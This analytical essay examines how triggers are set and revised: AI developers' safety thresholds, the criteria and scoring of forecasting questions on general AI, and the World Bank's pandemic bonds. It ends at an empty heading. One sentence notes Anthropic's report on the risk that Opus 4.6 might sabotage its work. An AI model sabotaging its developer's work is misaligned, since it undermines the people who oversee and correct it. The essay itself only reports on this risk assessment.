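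A more recent case involves the cyber security threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which was first published in December 2023, well before the company's models approached the levels it described. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and Reuters reported that it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had these capabilities. An acceleration threshold is harder to assess, because it requires evidence about the whole course of AI progress, while cyber tests can be run on a single model in a few weeks.

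### Revision as the threshold approaches

Critics reply that developers revise thresholds when the thresholds start to constrain them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The October 2024 version turned this ability into a checkpoint that called for more testing and preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first chosen, required the stronger safeguards.

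Critics can also point to the timing of Anthropic's policy changes in 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy omitted both that threshold and the commitment to state-level security at the higher threshold.

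The first of these changes did little to reduce Anthropic's burden. Anthropic already had the security that AI R&D-4 required, and it published a report alongside its determination on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which served much the same purpose as the affirmative case. The current policy also extends regular risk reports to all deployed models. Dropping the commitment to state-level security mattered far more, because it was the expensive commitment and the one Anthropic could not be sure of meeting.

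Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the highest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to satisfy, but thought it more honest to change the policy openly before reaching them. It also argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

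These reasons are serious, especially the last, but one piece of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites RAND's view that level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is not currently possible, but the new policy recommends roughly level 4 for automated research. Anthropic could also have used the argument about careless competitors in 2023, when it made its original promise, and the 2025 footnote had already provided for it. The difference by the time of the new policy was that the higher thresholds were closer.

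OpenAI and Microsoft also renegotiated as the event neared, but each needed the other's consent. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without the consent of anyone outside Anthropic. The people the safeguards were meant to protect receive an explanation, but they cannot demand concessions in exchange.

The post criticising OpenAI's threshold proposes taking the decision away from the developer. A company would have to halt when METR's time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. This would remove both the choice of baseline and the need to attribute progress to AI. Capability would trigger the halt, without a wait for several months of acceleration. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, so METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would have put the model either a factor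 of 30 below the threshold or almost at it. The independent body would still have had to choose a rule for cheating and build much longer tasks.

A smaller reform, possible without a better metric, would be to require advance notice before a policy is weakened. Anthropic currently has to publish a revised policy only on or before the day it takes effect. It could instead require six months' notice for any change that raises a threshold or weakens a duty, while letting stricter changes take effect at once. A company that expected to cross a threshold soon could not then remove the obligation just before it became due, and critics would have time to respond while the old terms still applied.

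## Forecasting questions on the arrival of general AI

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, has collected predictions about the date of general AI since 2020. Its forecasters have almost no influence over when general AI arrives, whereas a developer judging its own models against a safety threshold has a lot of control over the result. But somebody still has to write a test for general AI in advance, which forecasters call the question's resolution criteria. The question resolves when somebody applies the criteria and declares an answer. Resolution triggers the forecaster's reward, which is a score.

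The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, including Manheim, 2020) says that a forecasting target usually has to be precise enough to evaluate unambiguously. It adds that no metrics existed for progress towards a target as ambitious as general machine intelligence.

### Why an honest probability pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening and submits a forecast of *f*, the expected score is

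0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*² = 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

The last term is zero only when *f* is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by submitting 70%. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. A rule that used the unsquared difference would not be proper, because the same forecaster would do best by submitting 100%.

| Forecast submitted | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
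| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting her true probability that the question will resolve yes, which may differ from her probability that general AI will exist. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that general AI will exist by 2035. She also thinks the resolution criteria have a 20% chance of missing it if it exists and a 10% chance of being met if it does not. Her best forecast is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A reader who takes 59% as her probability of general AI will be off by 11 percentage points, and the gap grows as the criteria become more likely to miss general AI.

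### Metaculus's two questions

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier of Metaculus's two main questions. Its original version, Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. A single system has to pass all four, and it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in a game.

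The harder question is about the "first general AI system". At least some people can pass its tests, according to the copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. It also requires a single system and adds a physical task.

| Question | Test | State of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Contest last held in 2019 |
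| Weakly general AI | 90% on Winogrande or similar, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | Saturated |
| Weakly general AI | A score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Score reached; paper exam discontinued |
| Weakly general AI | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026 |
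| First general AI | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No widely accepted pass |
| First general AI | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | No widely accepted pass |
| First general AI | An average of 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Saturated |
| First general AI | 90% at the first attempt on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Developers now mostly report newer tests |

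In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, the judges deliberately ask questions that favour the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, so the result may count towards the easier question but is little evidence of how a model would do in a two-hour adversarial test.

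The SAT item shows that a test can be hard to apply even after systems reach the required score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800, well above the required score. But the criteria also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders cannot check for a model trained on much of the internet. A judge who demanded proof could therefore fail a system far better at mathematics than GPT-4.

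Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, wrote in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only remaining test for weakly general AI. Specialised programs had finished the game years earlier, but with far more practice than the 100 hours the test allows. A developer has little commercial reason to find out whether its best general model could do it within that limit. The criteria partly allow for this by accepting a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system would pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote.

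### What the dates measure

Saved copies of Metaculus's question list show how the median forecasts have moved.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the date for the first general AI moved four months earlier. The same news about AI progress is unlikely to have caused both changes. One explanation is that the question on weakly general AI, the easier standard, had come to depend mainly on whether anyone would run the Atari test. Its median forecast had already been wrong once. The median was 18 October 2025 when *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold, a rival prediction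 site. A trader there bet against that date because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system.

The October 2026 range for weakly general AI is also odd because it started on 23 September 2026, more than a month before the date of the copy. If this range covers the middle half of the forecast, as Metaculus ranges usually do, forecasters gave about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared in public. Some of them may not have updated old forecasts. But the criteria also allow a past date, because the question resolves to the day when developers first described the system, even if the judges accept the claim much later, so the event could already have happened without anyone knowing.

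Requiring one system to pass four tests makes a false trigger less likely, because a narrow program might pass one test but is unlikely to pass all four. But it also makes misses more likely. If general AI existed and each test had an independent 90% chance of being run and accepted within a year, the chance of all four being run and accepted in that time would be only 66%.

The larger doubt is whether passing the tests would show that a system was general AI. People who do well in SAT mathematics can usually learn a wide range of office jobs, but a model can do well without being able to keep track of a project for a month. The tests were reasonable proxies in 2020, when systems that failed them also failed at most ordinary work. Now models have passed several of them and still cannot do many ordinary jobs unaided. Even the harder question may be too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong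 AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the system which resolved it would not deserve to be called general AI. Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence about opinion, but the model car and two-hour conversation tests leave most economically valuable work untested.

Errors in dating the arrival of general AI can also affect other questions. Metaculus has questions about the world "five years after AGI". In one of them, 41 forecasters collectively give a 1% chance that a windfall clause will have been activated by then. If the criteria for AGI were met three years before general AI arrived, forecasters would be judged on a world that had had it for only two years, when a developer's profits might still be far below 1% of gross world product.

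### Leaving the decision to a panel

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asks a question that resolves when most members of its expert panel agree that AGI exists. Under the definition they apply, the AI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. These dates are about 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the first general AI, but different definitions could explain much of the gap. The experts' date of 2050 also makes general AI look nearer than they think it is, because it assumes agreement before 2100. An 80% chance of agreement, half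 of it by 2050, implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

A panel can ignore a discontinued contest or a flawed exam, consider evidence that nobody had thought of when the question was written, and reject a system that passes every test but is useless at work. It is therefore better at avoiding the kind of miss that threatens the Metaculus questions. However, forecasters must predict the panellists' opinions as well as progress in AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even people who agree on a definition based on human performance can disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The institute has specified which humans set the standard, but the requirement of "every" occupation still allows a panellist to hold out over one unusual job.

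Panellists may also raise their standards as AI improves. Suppose the share who think general AI exists rises from 30% to 48%, then stays there for a decade because panellists raise new objections to each new system. The question would remain unresolved for those ten years, even though nearly half the experts thought the event had already happened. Publishing the share every year would be more informative than a single date, and would show whether the majority rule was the only thing preventing the question from being resolved.

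The panellists have a smaller conflict of interest, because they are forecasters too. Someone who had predicted 2050 might be slow to recognise general AI in 2035. With many panellists, one vote seldom matters, so this incentive is much weaker than OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI under its contract with Microsoft. The institute could weaken it further by having one group forecast and another vote.

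The choice between fixed criteria and later judgment should therefore depend on how long the question will be open. Named tests are likely to remain relevant over two or three years, and forecasters benefit from knowing exactly what they are predicting. If the question is open for 30 years, the tests will almost certainly become obsolete, so a panel with written standards and a rule for replacing members seems safer.

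The Metaculus question *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, by the user uganda, is an extreme case of relying on later judgment. It asks how many hours the AGI had been online before the public knew about it, as agreed by historians 50 years later. The median of 60 forecasters was about 1,210 hours, or 50 days. Historians could use documents that are secret today, but most of the forecasters will be old or dead by the time anyone can score their forecasts.

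### Questions that may never pay out

A proper scoring rule gives little incentive to think carefully if the reward is far in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 paid in 50 years is worth $87 today. If a week of research would raise the expected payment by $50, the forecaster gains about $4 in today's money.

The incentive is worse when the event would prevent forecasters from being rewarded. Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and its 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance in October 2026. Nobody could receive points for a correct "yes", so a forecaster who cares only about her score should submit 0%, whatever she believes.

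The same distortion arises whenever payment is less likely after one answer than after the other. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability *p*. The organisers will pay with probability *a* if it happens and *b* if it does not, and the prize is $1 minus the Brier score. Her best forecast is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and thinks the organisers would pay 20% of the time after a catastrophe and 90% of the time otherwise, she should submit 2.4% to maximise her expected payment. A larger prize would not help, because it multiplies both possible payments equally. The organisers have to make the chance of payment independent of the event, for instance by paying before anyone knows whether it will happen.

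### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups, and rewarding each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. Scores are available as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about the next century.

Suppose two groups of three forecast the chance that general AI will exist by 2060. The first group submits 30%, 40% and 70%, and the second submits 35%, 45% and 50%. The second group's median is 45%, so the first group's squared errors are 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.0625. The forecaster who submitted 40% wins the largest prize and the one who submitted 70% wins the smallest, whether or not general AI arrives by 2060.

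People may guess what others think without studying the question. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can submit 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three submit the same number. When they do, none of them can gain by changing their number alone, so all three submitting 0 is as stable as all three submitting 500 million.

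The designers' solution is to include someone known to work hard. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does serious modelling, they cannot win by submitting 0. They have to do the modelling too, to predict what she will submit. The most accurate answer would then be what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

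The argument depends on serious work leading everyone to about the same number. The paper's formal model makes a similar assumption. It gives each forecaster some desire to be right, with weight α, and a prize for being close to the group's average, with weight π. (The model uses an average for simplicity, although the experiments used medians.) The best forecast is then

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the group's average) / (α + π).

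In the model, each forecaster's only information is one independent, unbiased piece of evidence. If it points to 2050, then 2050 is her best estimate of both the true date and the other forecasters' answers, so she submits it.

The result changes if forecasters also share some information. For example, everyone may have read the same survey, which points to 2060. Each has also done private research that is as reliable as the survey, and one forecaster's research points to 2040. Her honest estimate is 2050, halfway between them. But she knows that the others have seen the survey and not her research. In the model's equilibrium with α and π equal, she gives her own research a weight of one third instead of one half, so she submits about 2053. If all the forecasters cared only about the prize, they would all submit 2060, and their private research would not affect their forecasts.

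Karger and colleagues recognise the problem of private information and recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a given article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A large team is therefore likely to find an article that is only moderately obscure, but if each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. The most useful evidence about general AI may be even harder to find, because much of it is inside a few companies.

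They also consider forecasters who expect their colleagues to be biased, who are lazy, or who have a friend on the other team. Their remedies include choosing people with good records, having outside judges rate written explanations, and keeping team membership anonymous.

### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of Covid-19 cases in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third by random draw. The table gives standardised errors, where lower is better.

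| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by the actual outcome, and clearly better than random prizes. It did slightly worse when forecasters also had to describe their uncertainty. This is good evidence that predicting a panel's forecasts can motivate people to work. But the panel was more accurate than the forecasters, and the questions were about the near future, with plenty of past data, so the experiment could not test what happens when the panel is wrong.

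The second experiment came closer to doing so. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the total. No one could ever check most of these answers, because the United States would not try each policy separately from the same starting point. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

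Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when the country reported just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when it had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Skilled teams can therefore agree closely on one part of a problem while sharing a large error on another. The teams' ranking of policies may still have been right, since a forecaster can underestimate a pandemic and still know which measures work best.

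Nineteen participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always submitted their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes had not. These seven estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues consider small. The incentive to misreport beliefs may be stronger for questions about general AI, where opinions differ much more.

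### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for four months in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. The organisers could score short-term questions against outcomes. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, so participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

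*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out the reasoning for such tournaments. It calls pairing a long-term question with a reciprocal one "shadowing". The pairing gives forecasters feedback within days, and asking separately for their own beliefs and their predictions of others avoids mixing the two into one number. Forecasters still have to wait to be rewarded for an honest belief about 2100, but they don't have to hide a dissenting view to win the prize for predicting the others.

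The tournament also showed how much the highest-scoring answer under reciprocal scoring depends on whose forecasts participants have to predict. According to the institute's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments did little to narrow the gap. The highest-scoring answer would have been about eight times higher with the AI experts as the reference group than with the superforecasters.

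Squared error also barely penalizes mistakes about such small probabilities. A forecaster who submits 3% when the reference median is 0.38% has a squared error of only 0.0007. With a $1,000 prize that falls in proportion to squared error, being wrong by a factor of eight would cost 69 cents. A logarithmic rule, or one based on the ratio between the two forecasts, would give forecasters more reason to care about the difference.

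### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters answer one after another, each seeing all earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecast then replaces the outcome, and nearly all forecasters are paid according to whether they moved the market towards it. The last few get a flat fee, because too few forecasts follow theirs to judge them by.

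If a forecaster moves the market from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is proportional to

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the market stands at 50%, the final forecast is 70%, and the organisers multiply this formula by $1,000. A forecaster who moved the market to 70% earns $82, and one who moved it to 90% loses $71. Random closing matters because a forecaster who knew hers was the last scored answer could choose a number that benefited her or a friend.

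This design has two advantages over scoring two groups against each other. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast and usually knows more than they did, so her answer is a better substitute for the truth. A forecaster with unusual evidence also has less reason to suppress it, since later participants can infer from her forecast that she has found something. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone expects the others to be honest. But this does not rule out other equilibria. If people expect later forecasters to ignore a new argument, they will lose money by acting on it, even if the argument is sound.

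### Postponing the answer until after general AI

*Can We Place Trust in Post-AGI Forecasting Evaluations?* (2025), a forum post, considers having organisers record forecasts now and score them after general AI exists, when far more capable systems could investigate the answers. These systems might be able to settle questions that are too expensive or difficult for people today, such as whether a particular safety policy had reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Forecasters would then have to predict what a better-informed judge would conclude, rather than each other's opinions.

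Forecasters would still have to believe that the judge would be impartial and that somebody would pay them. A company's own AI system might be a poor judge of whether that company had acted recklessly. Payment could also be worth less after general AI arrives, for example if the technology made everyone rich. If a forecaster thinks money will be worth a quarter as much to her after general AI arrives, the formula for unequal payments applies again. If she believes there is a 50% chance of general AI by the scoring date, she should submit 20%.

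The proposal is also partly circular, because the organisers cannot begin scoring until someone decides that general AI exists. If they used Metaculus's criteria, a missing Atari result could delay every other answer. They could avoid this by fixing a date, such as 2050, and using the best judges available then. If general AI had not arrived, the judges would be weaker than hoped, but the forecasters would still get a result.

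### Agreement and truth

The main objection to reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets is that they reward agreement rather than truth. Karger and colleagues accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting events. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that people can check. They also propose asking about early indicators of a distant event, so that the panel can be corrected against real outcomes along the way.

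A question from the 2022 tournament shows both the force of the objection and the value of this reply. It was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in a 2025 follow-up that the median superforecaster had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the median expert 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A forecaster who had submitted 50% would have had a squared error of 0.23 against the superforecasters' median, more than almost anyone who stayed near the consensus. Against the actual outcome, her error would have been 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' median.

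Because this question resolved, organisers could recognise the dissenter within three years and give her more influence over later panels. That would help forecast general AI only if people who are right about early indicators are also right about the event itself. The follow-up found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so better short-term records would not have settled the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters.

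Forecasters who do well on one kind of question may also do poorly on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. Researchers could discover this because some conditional questions resolve. They can't similarly check whether a good record on ordinary questions carries over to predicting the date of the first general AI.

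## The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a trigger that can be compared with the events it was meant to detect, which is not yet possible for any of these AI triggers. The Bank fixed the trigger in 2017, and two major outbreaks followed within three years. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020 without triggering a payout. Covid-19 triggered one in April 2020, after the virus had reached most countries.

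Pandemics are not strictly one-time events, but a coronavirus pandemic had no known precedent. Because the bonds also ran for only three years, their designers could not count on a second chance to correct the trigger.

Donors sent too little money, too late, during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. In January 2015, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing*, Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, proposed arranging the money before the next outbreak instead of appealing for it afterwards. His proposal led to the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. When the bonds went on sale, Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) reported that money should now arrive much faster than it had in West Africa.

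### How investors insured poor countries

Buyers of a catastrophe bond pay up front and receive high interest. They get their money back when the bond matures unless a specified disaster happens, in which case some or all of it goes to the insured. World Bank (2017) set out the terms of the pandemic bonds, which were due to mature on 15 July 2020. Germany and Japan would pay the premiums, and any payout would go to the world's poorest countries, those eligible for cheap loans and grants from the Bank's International Development Association (IDA). The Bank also signed swaps, contracts under which other investors and insurers took on the same risk without buying a bond.

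| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | New pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Bond interest above LIBOR, a standard bank lending rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of their money | All of it |

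Together the bonds and swaps provided up to $425 million of cover, which the Bank called the insurance window. The facility also had a cash window of donated money, starting with €50 million from Germany. A steering body could release this money for outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' conditions, without any loss to investors.

### The conditions for a payout

An outbreak had to meet every condition at the same time. The table combines the coronavirus rules from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) with the higher Class A death threshold from Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. "Covered countries" are those that borrow from the World Bank, including middle-income countries, such as China, that could not receive a payout.

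| Condition | Threshold for a coronavirus | Unwanted payout it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 250 in covered countries for Class B, more than 2,500 for Class A | For an outbreak that ordinary health budgets could handle |
| Cases | 250 in a rolling count | For an outbreak that had almost ended |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of all reported cases confirmed | For suspected cases that turned out to be another disease |
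| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | For an epidemic within one country |
| Duration | 12 weeks since the outbreak began | For an alarm that soon passed |
| Growth | Exponential growth in total cases in covered countries | For an outbreak already in decline |

Most of the purposes in the last column are inferences from the rules. For the growth condition, *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) suggests that investors may have wanted evidence that countries would still need the money when it arrived.

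Since the conditions all had to hold at the same time, the bonds could not pay out until the slowest one was met. Lowering the death threshold would not bring the payout forward if the outbreak still had several weeks of the waiting period to run. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, which counts seven conditions, describes the World Bank's choice to wait until an outbreak was clearly becoming a pandemic rather than pay early and sometimes overreact.

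### Testing the trigger on simulated outbreaks

The World Bank says it chose the triggers with the World Health Organization (WHO), using historical data on the diseases covered. But only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the criteria, according to *Consider inequality*, an article on the effects of Covid-19. With two events in about 14 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every two years to one every nearly 60 years.

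The Bank therefore relied on simulation. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the Bank had selected AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe-modelling firm whose pandemic model already covered flu, coronaviruses and Ebola. Madhav and colleagues describe how such testing usually works. Modellers generate a large catalogue of plausible outbreaks, and the designers apply a draft trigger to each one. The designers look for misses and false triggers, adjust the thresholds and run the test again. A trigger that fires in 944 of 10,000 simulated years has an estimated 9.44% chance of firing in a given year.

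Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory of catastrophe bonds, lists that figure as the simulated chance of a payout from Class B and 4.92% as the chance for Class A. The average simulated loss, counting the years without a payout, was 7.74% of the money in Class B and 3.57% in Class A. Investors demanded interest well above these losses, partly because the model might be wrong.

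If the figures are annual, as they usually are for catastrophe bonds, Class B had about a 26% chance of paying out within three years. The expected payout from both classes, including swaps, was about $21 million a year. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years, or about $36 million a year, so each dollar of expected payout cost them about $1.67.

When Class A was triggered in the simulations, investors lost 73% of their money on average. Pandemic flu would have cost them everything and a coronavirus only 16.67%, so flu must have caused about two thirds of the simulated payouts. The modelled chance of a coronavirus outbreak large enough to trigger Class A works out at about 1.6% a year.

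Simulation was possible because the model could draw on many smaller outbreaks in which epidemiologists had observed how infections spread, as well as on pandemics. It could show how often the trigger would fire in simulated outbreaks, but not whether those outbreaks, or the way countries reported them, would resemble real ones. The 2020 payout is also weak evidence of the model's accuracy, since an event with a 26% chance is not very surprising.

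### Ebola in the Congo

The Ebola epidemic began in the eastern provinces of North Kivu and Ituri in 2018. Payouts for Ebola rose in steps with the number of deaths. Artemis reported that by December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30% loss on the Class B bonds. If the swaps had paid out in the same proportion, the insurance window would have released $45 million.

The bonds released nothing, because the disease had not crossed a border and so had not met the spread condition. Artemis (2019) reported 665 confirmed deaths by 7 April and said the epidemic had sped up in recent weeks. In June 2019, with almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, the disease reached Uganda, where a family had gone for treatment. The total death toll was now high enough for a 60% loss, or $90 million with the swaps. However, the bonds required 20 deaths in Uganda, and Madhav and colleagues record only four.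 The calculation agent also never confirmed that the growth condition had been met.

The cash window's steering body approved up to $20 million for this epidemic on 19 February 2019, half of it immediately, according to the World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility approves up to US$ 20 million contribution* (2019). The window's payments for the epidemic reached $50 million that year, after $11.4 million for a separate Congolese outbreak in 2018. The Congo therefore received about as much from the cash window as the first step of the insurance would have paid, but investors provided none of it.

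### Covid-19

On 5 January 2020, WHO notified the world of an unexplained pneumonia in China. By 25 February it had recorded 2,700 deaths, nearly all of them in China, enough to pass the death thresholds for both classes. Two days later Iran reported its 26th death, but the trigger required WHO's figures rather than a government's. The waiting period ended in late March.

On 2 March, some price sheets showed bids for the Class B bonds as low as 5 cents on the dollar. Investors thus considered a payout nearly certain more than six weeks before it was triggered.

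The growth condition was the last to be met. AIR, which was also the calculation agent, compared each week's figures with the next week's. In its first report, in early April, AIR found that growth was not positive. Artemis suggested that the shrinking outbreak in China might be the reason. For example, if weekly new cases fell from 5,000 to 500 in China while rising from 500 to 3,000 in the other covered countries, the combined figure would fall from 5,500 to 3,500 even though the outbreak outside China had grown sixfold. The contract's formula was more complicated, but any combined measure can hide growth in this way.

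AIR's second report, dated 16 April, used data from 31 March to 13 April and found that the condition had been met as of 31 March. The payout was announced on 17 April.

| Source | Share lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds | 16.67% of $225 million | $37.5 million |
| Class A swaps | 16.67% of $50 million | $8.3 million |
| Class B bonds | All | $95 million |
| Class B swaps | All | $55 million |
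| Total | | $195.8 million |

On 27 April, the steering body divided the money among 64 countries, which received between $1 million and $15 million each. All of it had reached them by 30 September, more than five months after the payout was triggered.

### Basis risk

Insurers use the term basis risk for the gap between what a trigger measures and the loss the insured suffers. An ordinary policy avoids most of this gap by paying for proven losses, but Madhav and colleagues note that proving them can take months or years. The pandemic bonds were parametric, meaning they paid a set amount when certain measurements reached set levels. Such a contract can pay within days or weeks because nobody has to assess the damage. For the same reason, the payment may be far too large or too small, or may not come at all.

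Madhav and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to say whether a trigger has worked. A policy pays when Nipah virus has killed 20 people. An outbreak in Bangladesh infects 40, of whom 20 recover and 19 die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, so the policy pays when the outbreak is already over. Investors might call this a false trigger, while the government might reply that it still has bills to pay.

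The pandemic bonds had a large basis risk because the trigger counted deaths in countries that could not receive the money. Deaths in China and Iran could help release funds for countries with hardly any cases, while more than a thousand deaths in the Congo, which was eligible, did not trigger a payout. The requirement that laboratories confirm at least 20% of reported cases added to the risk, because the countries with the fewest laboratories are often those that most need help. A country with 1,000 reported cases that could confirm only 150 would not have qualified.

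The cash window was meant to reduce this risk by letting people release money for outbreaks the trigger missed. It worked for Ebola, though its funds were much smaller than the insurance cover. Madhav and colleagues know of no similar facility with a remedy for false triggers.

Gaming was probably a smaller problem. In theory, a government could relax its disease controls to make a payout more likely, but few would let an epidemic spread for $15 million. Governments would be more likely to look harder for cases, which would raise the count and the chance of a payout. That would be good for public health, but investors would lose money on a risk that was priced using a model based on the old level of surveillance.

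### Critics and defenders

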